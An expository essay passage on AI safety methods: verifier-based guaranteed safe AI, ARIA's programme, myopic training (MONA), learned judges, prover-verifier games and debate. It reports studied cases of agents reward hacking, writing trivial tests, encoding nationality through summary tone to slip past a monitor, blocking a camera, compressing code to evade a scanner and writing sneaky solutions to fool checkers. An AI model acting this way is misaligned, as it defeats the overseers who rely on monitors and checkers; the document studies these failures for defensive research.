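The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will. The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone understands it, because no output takes effect unless it passes the verifier.

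The broomstick from section 2 is a small example. Its cauldron holds 100 litres and starts empty. In the world model, the broomstick adds between 4 and 6 litres in each minute that it pours, no other water enters or leaves, and the level gauge is accurate to within 2 litres. The specification requires that the cauldron never overflow and that it contain at least 90 litres after 23 minutes. An untrusted AI proposes a rule: at the start of each minute, pour if the gauge reads 92 or less.

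The proof has two parts:

1. If the gauge reads 92 or less, the true level is at most 94. One more minute adds at most 6 litres, so the level can't pass 100. When the broomstick doesn't pour, the level stays where it is.
2. If the true level is 90 or less, the gauge reads at most 92, so the broomstick pours and adds at least 4 litres. After 23 minutes it has either passed 90 litres already or poured every minute and added at least 92.

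The verifier would reject the rule with a cut-off of 93, because the gauge could read 93 when the true level was 95, and another 6 litres would bring it to 101. It would also reject a cut-off of 91, because the broomstick might stop at just over 89 litres.

The model gives a range for the flow but no probabilities within it. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this when the probabilities are unknown, and the proof must then cover every case in the range. They also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise further, so this broomstick gains nothing by adding another bucket once the cauldron is full.

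Their own examples range from tasks that look feasible soon to very ambitious ones:

| Task | World model | Specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translate a program from C to Rust | Permitted inputs and an attacker's abilities | Same behaviour as the original, without listed kinds of security flaw |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | How molecular structure relates to disease | Refuse sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, and accept beneficial ones |
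| Stabilise the climate | Climate dynamics under various interventions | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems |

Someone also has to write the proofs, and even for fairly simple software this has required scarce specialists. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI to write them. It would learn only mathematics and computer science, and would interact only with a theorem prover, which would make it close to Alice's oracle. Progress like OpenAI's makes this part of the plan look much more realistic than it did in 2024.

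### What the proof leaves out

The proof about the cauldron is valid, but the workshop could still flood. In the Disney film the broomstick multiplies, while the model includes only one broomstick. The specification also covers only the cauldron, so a rule that filled it perfectly but emptied a spare bucket onto the floor every minute would pass.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof covers only the model and the specification, and in open-ended work people can't write either accurately enough. Ordinary software has had the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have hacked formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware.

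They discuss the objection at length, mostly as a worry that the world is too complicated to model. Their first answer is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan that provably meets the specification for n steps then meets it in reality with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the cauldron's model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong in any minute, the guarantee holds with 98% probability over 23 minutes but only 24% over a day. This favours short tasks, and one suggestion is to authorise a system for a limited time and shut it down unless it passes verification again. But this error rate, ε, has to be right for the situations the AI's plan leads to, and a hard search for high-scoring plans may favour plans for which the model is wrong.

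Dalrymple and colleagues argue next that an AI has to predict the world well to be seriously dangerous, so if such AIs are possible, accurate enough models must be possible too. This is less convincing, because a harmful plan needs correct predictions only along the one route it takes, while a proof of safety has to rule out harm along every route. The AI's own model might also be unreadable. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. Instead, they would have the model list the things people might do, and require a proof of safety for each. If the list is broad enough to be safe, few useful plans may pass.

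Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit so that regulators and outsiders can challenge them. Engineers can also monitor those assumptions while the system runs. In the cauldron's model, the water rises by at most 6 litres a minute and each gauge reading is off by at most 2, so two readings a minute apart can differ by at most 10. If they differed by 12, a monitor could detect that the model was wrong and hand control to a simple backup that stops the pouring. These checks make errors easier to find, but they can't show that none remain.

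The specification is probably the harder part. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety they would provide, and the top level encodes everything that people might want in every context. This is the complete wish that the Outcome Pump's user needed (section 1), and limited AI was supposed to make writing it unnecessary. Lower levels include hand-written rules for limited properties, which are routine in the design of automatic controllers. But even a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify, because "harmful" has no agreed formal definition and an easily measured proxy may fail once an AI optimises against it.

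The approach therefore works best when the specification is short. Dalrymple and colleagues propose starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. For harms that are harder to specify, Bengio proposes using a cautious predictor to estimate their probability (section 8).

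### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million. Its programme, which began in 2024 under Dalrymple, aimed to run AI in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. He hoped that demonstrating this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

ARIA dropped much of that plan in November 2025, when it cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team. He thought these models would also benefit from training against a trusted proof kernel. A proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass a set of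 tests by handling only the cases tested.

ARIA later cancelled the second round of physical applications but let first-round projects finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The first plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the pace of progress has proved that assumption false. In her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme director Nora Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

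The programme now runs until the end of 2027 and concentrates on formal proof tools and cybersecurity. It has put £18 million originally meant for machine learning into building open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

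Software is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour is already close to mathematics, so the world model has less to leave out. HACMS, an American military research programme, has already produced formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this.

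But ARIA has given up the larger experiment, which would have tested whether an AI confined by a verifier could do valuable work in the physical world. Its new projects may show that AI can make software safer, but that would not show that a verifier can make a powerful AI safe.

As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the tooling budget therefore pays for ways to show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She lists how much AI agents can help the programme as an open question, because that still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Although a proof checker can reject an agent's invalid proof, it can't detect a misleading specification that the agent helped to write.

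## A short-sighted inventor with a far-sighted checker

A proof checker can judge a plan only if somebody has specified exactly what the plan must and mustn't do. Yudkowsky describes a looser way to divide the labour in a work of fiction, whose characters keep a list of principles for building a limited AI in a hurry. A reader reposted the list in 2022. Under the principle "separate superior questioners", one part of the AI works out how to do a task and ignores everything that happens after the task ends. A separate part then answers a safety question about the finished plan, such as whether a one-day job will have effects over the next year.

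Suppose the job is to paint a car pink by this evening. The inventor is myopic, meaning it considers only the results of the present step. It gains nothing from a plan that brings benefits next month, so it has no reason to collect money or influence for later. But it also has no reason to avoid pouring paint thinner down a drain that leads to somebody's well, so a separate checker has to look for harms like this.

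If the inventor asked the questions, it would need forecasts of next year. It could then start choosing plans for their effects that year, which would mean it was no longer short-sighted. A questioner that ran on the same algorithm would also probably share the inventor's blind spots.

Yudkowsky allows the questioner somewhat more cognitive power than the inventor because the questioner can do so little with it. The inventor picks one plan out of a vast number, so a flaw in its reasoning can affect every detail of the plan. The questioner only answers yes or no, and a bad answer sets off a simple warning. The questioner also needs the extra power, since tracing a year of side effects is harder than planning a day's work.

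Finally, the inventor must never use the answers to improve its plans. Suppose an inventor produces only harmful plans, and the questioner has an independent 2% chance of missing each one. If people stop and investigate at the first warning, a harmful plan gets through 2% of the time. If the inventor instead keeps submitting new plans until one passes, the chance that one gets through within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An inventor that learned from the answers would probably need fewer attempts. The drawback of this condition is that people learn from a warning that something is wrong but don't get a better plan.

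### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

The idea that short-sightedness removes the motive to seek power already had a mathematical treatment. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. (Michael Cohen later led the work on imitating people in section 4.)

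BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero. The agent maximises only its total reward in the current episode. By the time its words can affect anything outside, that total is final, so power over the outside world can't raise it.

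The agent still has to learn how its rewards work, and it might wrongly conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored. It could then trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past experience can't rule this hypothesis out. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise hypotheses that use a lot of memory to simulate events during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by β, a number below 1. With β = 0.1, a hypothesis that needs ten extra cells to model the outside world starts with a ten-billionth of the weight it would otherwise have.

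They prove two results about the long run:

- The agent eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses its messages in some early episodes and less and less often later.
- As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually settles on benign models of the world. In a benign model, nothing it causes outside the room can affect the current episode's rewards.

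Both results assume that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. This makes BoMAI hopelessly impractical to run, because it has to simulate the whole world many times. The safety result also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. As evidence for the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues note that fairly successful programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but this is only loosely related to the assumption. The safety result also doesn't cover the early episodes, when the agent may still believe a dangerous hypothesis.

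Even a benign BoMAI gets as much reward for a convincing answer as for a correct one. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. This seems reasonable for a mathematical argument but much less so for a new drug, because the operator may leave the room and have the drug made.

### Rewarding one step at a time

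*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied short-sightedness to the training of real models. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is the kind of limit on planning that DeepMind preferred to quantilisers in its safety plan (section 4). It is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps.

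Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that its action aᵢ in situation sᵢ leads to the highest expected total reward from then on. MONA counts only the current step:

- ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …
- MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here r is the reward for a step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In MONA, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An ordinary agent gets credit for an early action whenever it leads to more reward later, while a MONA agent gets that credit only if the overseer expected the action to help.

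Farquhar and colleagues analyse the difference with a diagram in which arrows run from each event to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward, whereas under MONA they stop at the current step. One path still runs through the overseer's approval, so the agent has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action.

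### Three experiments

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues built three settings where agents could carry out a multi-step hack. In each setting, they trained agents with both methods using the same feedback, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first setting, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the agent's tests it passed. The prompt told the agent that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have been too good for training to improve.

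After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed. Later it wrote programs that always returned a constant. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but did better on good tests that neither agent had seen. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

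A small calculation shows why. The tests' reward counted a tenth as much as the program's. Suppose trivial and varied tests are equally correct, and the agent's program passes all the trivial ones but only 70% of the varied ones:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary credit for the tests (γ = 1) | MONA credit for the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
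| Varied | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards trivial tests, while MONA doesn't push it either way. In this setting, MONA mostly preserved the model's existing habit of writing reasonable tests and didn't teach it to cover the problem. It might also have preserved the habits of a model that wrote worse tests.

In the second setting, the agent summarised an application for a $5,000 loan and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that used only cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

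The MONA agent scored about that. The ordinary agent scored higher because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitor hardly ever penalised. It credited a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 with a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had "very little disposable income". When Farquhar and colleagues switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's stayed the same.

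They also once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid it. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training, and found it easier to learn a code than to overcome that reluctance. If so, things other than a monitor's penalties can also lead a model to conceal its reasoning.

The third setting was a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each step, so it could do better by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. MONA's approval came from calculating how useful each move would be to an agent that played as intended.

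*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures for neural-network agents from DeepMind's published data. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%. DeepMind's researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating. MONA therefore does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

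They used simpler agents to test horizons between one step and the whole game. Longer horizons made cheating more common, but without approval the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval.

In a fourth setting, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several signals, such as an opening bid of 0.0001 from the one willing to pay more, but they never settled into a pattern, so there was no stable collusion to prevent.

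These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive it is meant to remove. They are weaker evidence about realistic work, because the researchers designed the settings to make the hacks easy to learn and observe, and both language-model tasks had only two steps.

### When the checker steers the search

MONA's overseer is separate from the agent and looks further ahead, as Yudkowsky's principle requires. But the overseer's approval is also the training signal, so training steers the agent towards whatever the overseer likes. With enough training, the agent might learn to propose steps that look better than they are, as happens when developers optimise too hard against a reward model (section 4).

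This changes how powerful the checker can safely be. Better forecasting does no harm in a questioner that only raises warnings, but under MONA it can bring the hack back. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy's decisions responded to tone. The researchers expect the same problem with a prediction market, in which people bet on how well the agent will do. Traders who noticed the tone code would correctly predict a high reward, but their bets wouldn't show that the agent would earn it in a way nobody wanted.

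Approval therefore has to depend on whether the overseer can see why a step is good. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. At the safest end, the overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the job themselves. A less restrictive overseer estimates how useful a step will be if the agent carries on, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. At the other end, the overseer waits for the final result and rewards each step accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

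The researchers avoided this difficulty in the camera game because they could calculate nearly perfect approval. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the calculated approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended play, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

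That agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. He acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make it competent or bring the cheating back, so the experiment doesn't settle whether MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

Designers could follow Yudkowsky's principle more closely by adding a second checker whose answers never enter training. DeepMind's researchers in effect had one, since they exposed the hacks using programming tests and switched nationalities that the agents had never trained against.

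Farquhar and colleagues describe how ordinary training can teach an agent to evade a checker. Suppose an agent learning to make money discovers that it can send out ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If training then penalises the agent for each detection, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. A MONA agent would have no reason to compress the code unless that made the step look better to the overseer.

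### Hacks in one step, and good plans nobody understands

MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could look up the expected answers in its tests and write a program that just lists them. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and too small to do unacceptable damage. Nobody knows how small that is for a very capable AI. If launching another program counts as one step, the agent could set off a long-term plan while considering only the current step.

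Shortening the horizon doesn't reliably make an agent safer or weaker. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets the maximum reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. A myopic agent might similarly carry out the first half of a long hack because that half looked good by itself. It might also have learned long-term goals elsewhere in its training, since MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning.

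The other drawback is lower performance, because the restriction that blocks harmful plans nobody understands also blocks excellent ones. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so a MONA agent would have been very unlikely to learn it.

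A MONA agent can still do better than the people it learns from. Suppose the approval for each action is the reward an expert would collect if they took over afterwards. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert finished the job. The expert's own choice is always one of the options, so the agent never does worse than the expert at any step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it also earns at least as much of the stated reward overall, which makes MONA at least as good as perfect imitation by that measure. If the approval came from the best possible policy instead, the agent would be optimal, but anyone who could supply such approval would already know how to do the task perfectly.

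In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and they advised improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a rare hidden failure would be intolerable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch every such failure.

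## An inventor judged by a learned checker

MONA relies on an overseer that can be wrong. Any checker of a business plan, a drug trial or a research proposal can also be wrong, because none of these comes with a formal proof that a small program could verify. The checker has to be a person or a trained model, and its mistakes limit how much protection it gives.

### What a 1% error rate costs

Suppose 1% of an inventor's proposals are good, and the checker misjudges 1% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals:

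| | Good | Bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted | 100 | 9,900 |
| Passed | 99 | 99 |

Suppose a checker judges both good and bad proposals correctly 99% of the time. If one proposal in 100 is good, half of the proposals that pass are bad. On a harder task, where only one in 1,000 is good, 91% of those that pass are bad.

In the first case, an inventor that retries until something passes is as likely to get a bad proposal through as a good one. Training can make this worse. Suppose the checker would pass the same 99 bad proposals every time. Training rewards whatever passes, so a perfect learner would end up producing only proposals like the 198 that passed. The checker would then have an excellent approval rate because it approved everything, but its error rate on the bad proposals it sees would have risen from 1% to 100%. If the bad proposals that pass are easier to produce than good ones,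 they would probably make up more than half of the inventor's output.

A second checker helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, because it would then pass about 98 of the 99 remaining good proposals and only about one of the 99 bad ones. It adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 83 cases in which one model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. On seven sets of tasks, taking the median of several judges never clearly beat the best single judge. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with a reference label, and some of the labels may be mistaken. The judges' mistakes also tend to favour the inventor. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the errors by the three best small judges came from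 accepting wrong answers.

A stronger checker isn't always safer either. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a programming task about time intervals, in which a search for high-scoring programs exploited a misconception about intervals that touch. The more expensive judge praised the bug. When it tried the task itself, it succeeded once in three attempts, and its programs contained versions of the same misconception. A smaller judge succeeded all three times and wasn't misled by the bug. Three attempts per task is very little evidence, but having a judge try the task first costs only 3 to 15 pence per judge.

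### Is checking easier than inventing?

Christiano argues that checking is usually much easier than inventing, including in research. A reader can spot a flaw in an argument they would never have thought of, and a pilot can tell that an aircraft handles badly without being able to design one. If he is right, people can train an AI to do better work than their own by rewarding what they recognise as good. Other AIs can help them judge the work by pointing out flaws.

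Yudkowsky agrees that when people can verify that a problem has been solved, they can train a system to solve it, at least to some extent. But on some questions people can't tell good answers from bad ones, and he thinks AI alignment is full of these. He imagines that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would tell it honestly if its forecast of AGI in 2050 was groundless. Whenever it held an essay contest on what it was getting wrong, its judges gave the prize to somebody who reassured them. An AI trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to be reassuring. He expects a system trained on a checker's verdicts to learn to exploit the checker's flaws, unless somebody has a clever way to prevent it.

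Most of Christiano's examples involve work that nobody has selected for its ability to fool the reader. A referee who catches nearly all honest mistakes may catch few of the mistakes that survive a long search for something the referee will accept. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) measures this in models trained on an AI judge's verdicts. In one experiment, between steps 101 and 150 of training, the judge accepted 99.97% of the wrong answers that were complete and 97% of those that had been cut off before the end. The model's answers contained ordinary faults, such as a wrong set-up or a slip in arithmetic, rather than a special string of text that fooled the judge.

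One reply to Yudkowsky is to keep a checker out of training and use it only to test finished models. If the checker rejects a model, the developers start again with a different method. Suppose one method in ten produces an honest model, and the checker passes 95% of honest models and 5% of dishonest ones. Then 68% of the models that pass are honest. Training against the same checker could teach a dishonest model to pass every time. Repeated rejection still favours models whose faults the checker can't detect, but much more slowly than training does.

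In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused verification, which judges the finished work, from process-focused verification, which relies on trust in how it was produced. Testing how much electricity a new solar cell produces is output-focused. Trusting the cell because its maker has produced many others that work, or because it was built on sound principles, is process-focused. He counts an independent auditor's report as output-focused, but not a report from an auditor that the maker funds and staffs. A checker trained on the same data as the inventor could resemble the second auditor.

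Carlsmith sees much of the alignment problem as how to cope when people can rely less on judging outputs. If nobody can tell whether an AI's research is sound, people need some reason to trust how the AI produced it. His definition of verification requires only justified confidence, not proof.

A correct output can also come from the wrong process. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for solutions to science problems that reach the answer by a shortcut. A model might find a number by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains it, without doing the analysis the problem was meant to test. Every step is correct, so looking for mistakes in the steps doesn't help much. When a step-by-step checker flagged a shortcut, it was right only about 42% of the time. Judges from different companies also disagreed about what counts as a shortcut. On the same 300 solutions, Gemini flagged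 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve.

### Training the inventor to be checkable

Designers can make the checker's job easier by training the inventor to write clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged these less accurately than the solutions the model had written before this training.

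The researchers then trained an inventor and a much smaller checker in rounds:

1. The checker learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The inventor practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the checker. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do.
3. The inventor's new solutions go into the examples for the next round's checker, and both models restart from their original state.

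With each round, the inventor took longer to find convincing errors in its sneaky role. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single subtle one, such as a sentence wrongly translated into an equation. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers that played only the sneaky role. Within 8,000 training steps, none of them beat a checker with a hundredth of the inventor's computing power, except in the first round. Some attacks kept working for several rounds against a checker with a thousandth of the inventor's computing power.

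With a ten-thousandth of the inventor's computing power, the checker was too weak and training became unstable. A checker as large as the inventor didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the inventor could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

The results carried over to people with limited time, who judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately as training went on. However, the second finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

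The final helpful model was as easy to check as the original and much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by reasoning in any form and then writing a separate solution for the checker.

The experiment doesn't settle Yudkowsky's objection, because the researchers had an answer key. They always knew which solutions were wrong, so they could use each new trick to train the next checker. Without a key, nobody could have labelled the best sneaky solutions as wrong.

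### A grader for proofs, and a grader for the grader

Written proofs are a harder test because there may be no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Experts first scored a sample of proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The model wrote an analysis and a score for each proof, and received more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

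The grader could still earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. So experts also scored the grader's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults an analysis reports are real and justify the score it gives the proof. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader scored proofs as accurately as before. The meta-verifier produced these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than expert ratings would have been.

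Shao and colleagues then trained an inventor to write a proof and grade it honestly:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the inventor's score for its own proof and the grader's score. If the grader gives a proof 0, an inventor that reports the fatal flaw and explains it well gets a reward of 0.24, while one that scores its proof 1 gets 0. Before this training, models that wrote and assessed a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the grader easily found faults.

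As the inventor improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. For each proof, the grader writes many analyses and the meta-verifier checks every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with the experts'.

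In the hardest tests, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, graded each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts then marked its top proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 gradings. When the system didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

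This is good evidence for Christiano's side, because the inventor trained against a learned checker and mathematical experts then judged much of its best work to be correct. But repeated grading only catches errors that the grader sometimes detects. If the grader has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw on each reading, the flaw survives 64 independent readings about 0.1% of the time. If it never detects the flaw, the automatic procedure labels the proof correct and trains the next grader to accept it. Mathematicians can discover such errors afterwards because they largely agree on what a valid proof is, whereas people agree much less about what makes a good economic policy.

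### Two inventors and a judge

Debate is a way to help a judge who couldn't assess the work alone. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. One AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that the attacker can lead the judge to one small point that settles the matter.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a shared library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A judge can quickly check which version is running without understanding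 the rest of the program.

This fails if the attacker knows there is an error but can't find it, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor would take far too long. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and Bob has to guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten more. His chance of guessing right six times in a row is one in a million.

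Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Bob give probabilities instead. He might give each range a 1 in 10 chance of containing a factor. Alice then has to pick a range and claim that his figure is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how wrong the figure is. Since she can't find the factor either, she gains very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep her gains small on average with computing effort comparable to hers. The number of sub-claims at each step has to stay small, because his effort grows exponentially with it. Their July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original theorem.

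### The newest theorem

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for every question. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, and they debate it in the same way. At the last level, a person judges a single simple claim.

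Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support some method, and lists 66 that she says do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of picking a false one. If she had listed only 50 papers, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and his chance could be as low as 1 in 50.

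For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more. The weights in any set of sub-claims whose reversal would change the conclusion must add up to at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible total, called ρ (rho), and picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims form such a set, so his chance of picking one is at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is about 3.9. With 50 papers, ρ is 50.

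Over d levels, Bob reaches a false claim with probability of at least:

(1/ρ)ᵈ

With ρ at most 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching a lie. Each debate ends with one human judgement, whereas checking the whole argument, with 99 sub-claims at each level, would require about 970,000 judgements. Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it uses only people's judgements and not how they reach them.

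The theorem assumes that Alice can find an argument that isn't too sensitive and answer every sub-question in it correctly. It also assumes that all parties agree on a valid rule for combining the answers, such as majority vote. An honest Alice would lose if her only argument were a long chain in which every link has to hold. Li and colleagues think people should distrust such arguments anyway when each link depends on a fuzzy human judgement. That seems a sensible safety rule, but it would exclude a lot of good reasoning.

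The most important assumption is that the human judgements at the end are correct. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that people may need to make very few judgements even on complex questions, but then each mistake matters more. In the example above, suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and the errors are independent. Over 190 debates with an honest Alice, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is about 85%. The designers would have to allow some rejections, which would make lies harder to catch.

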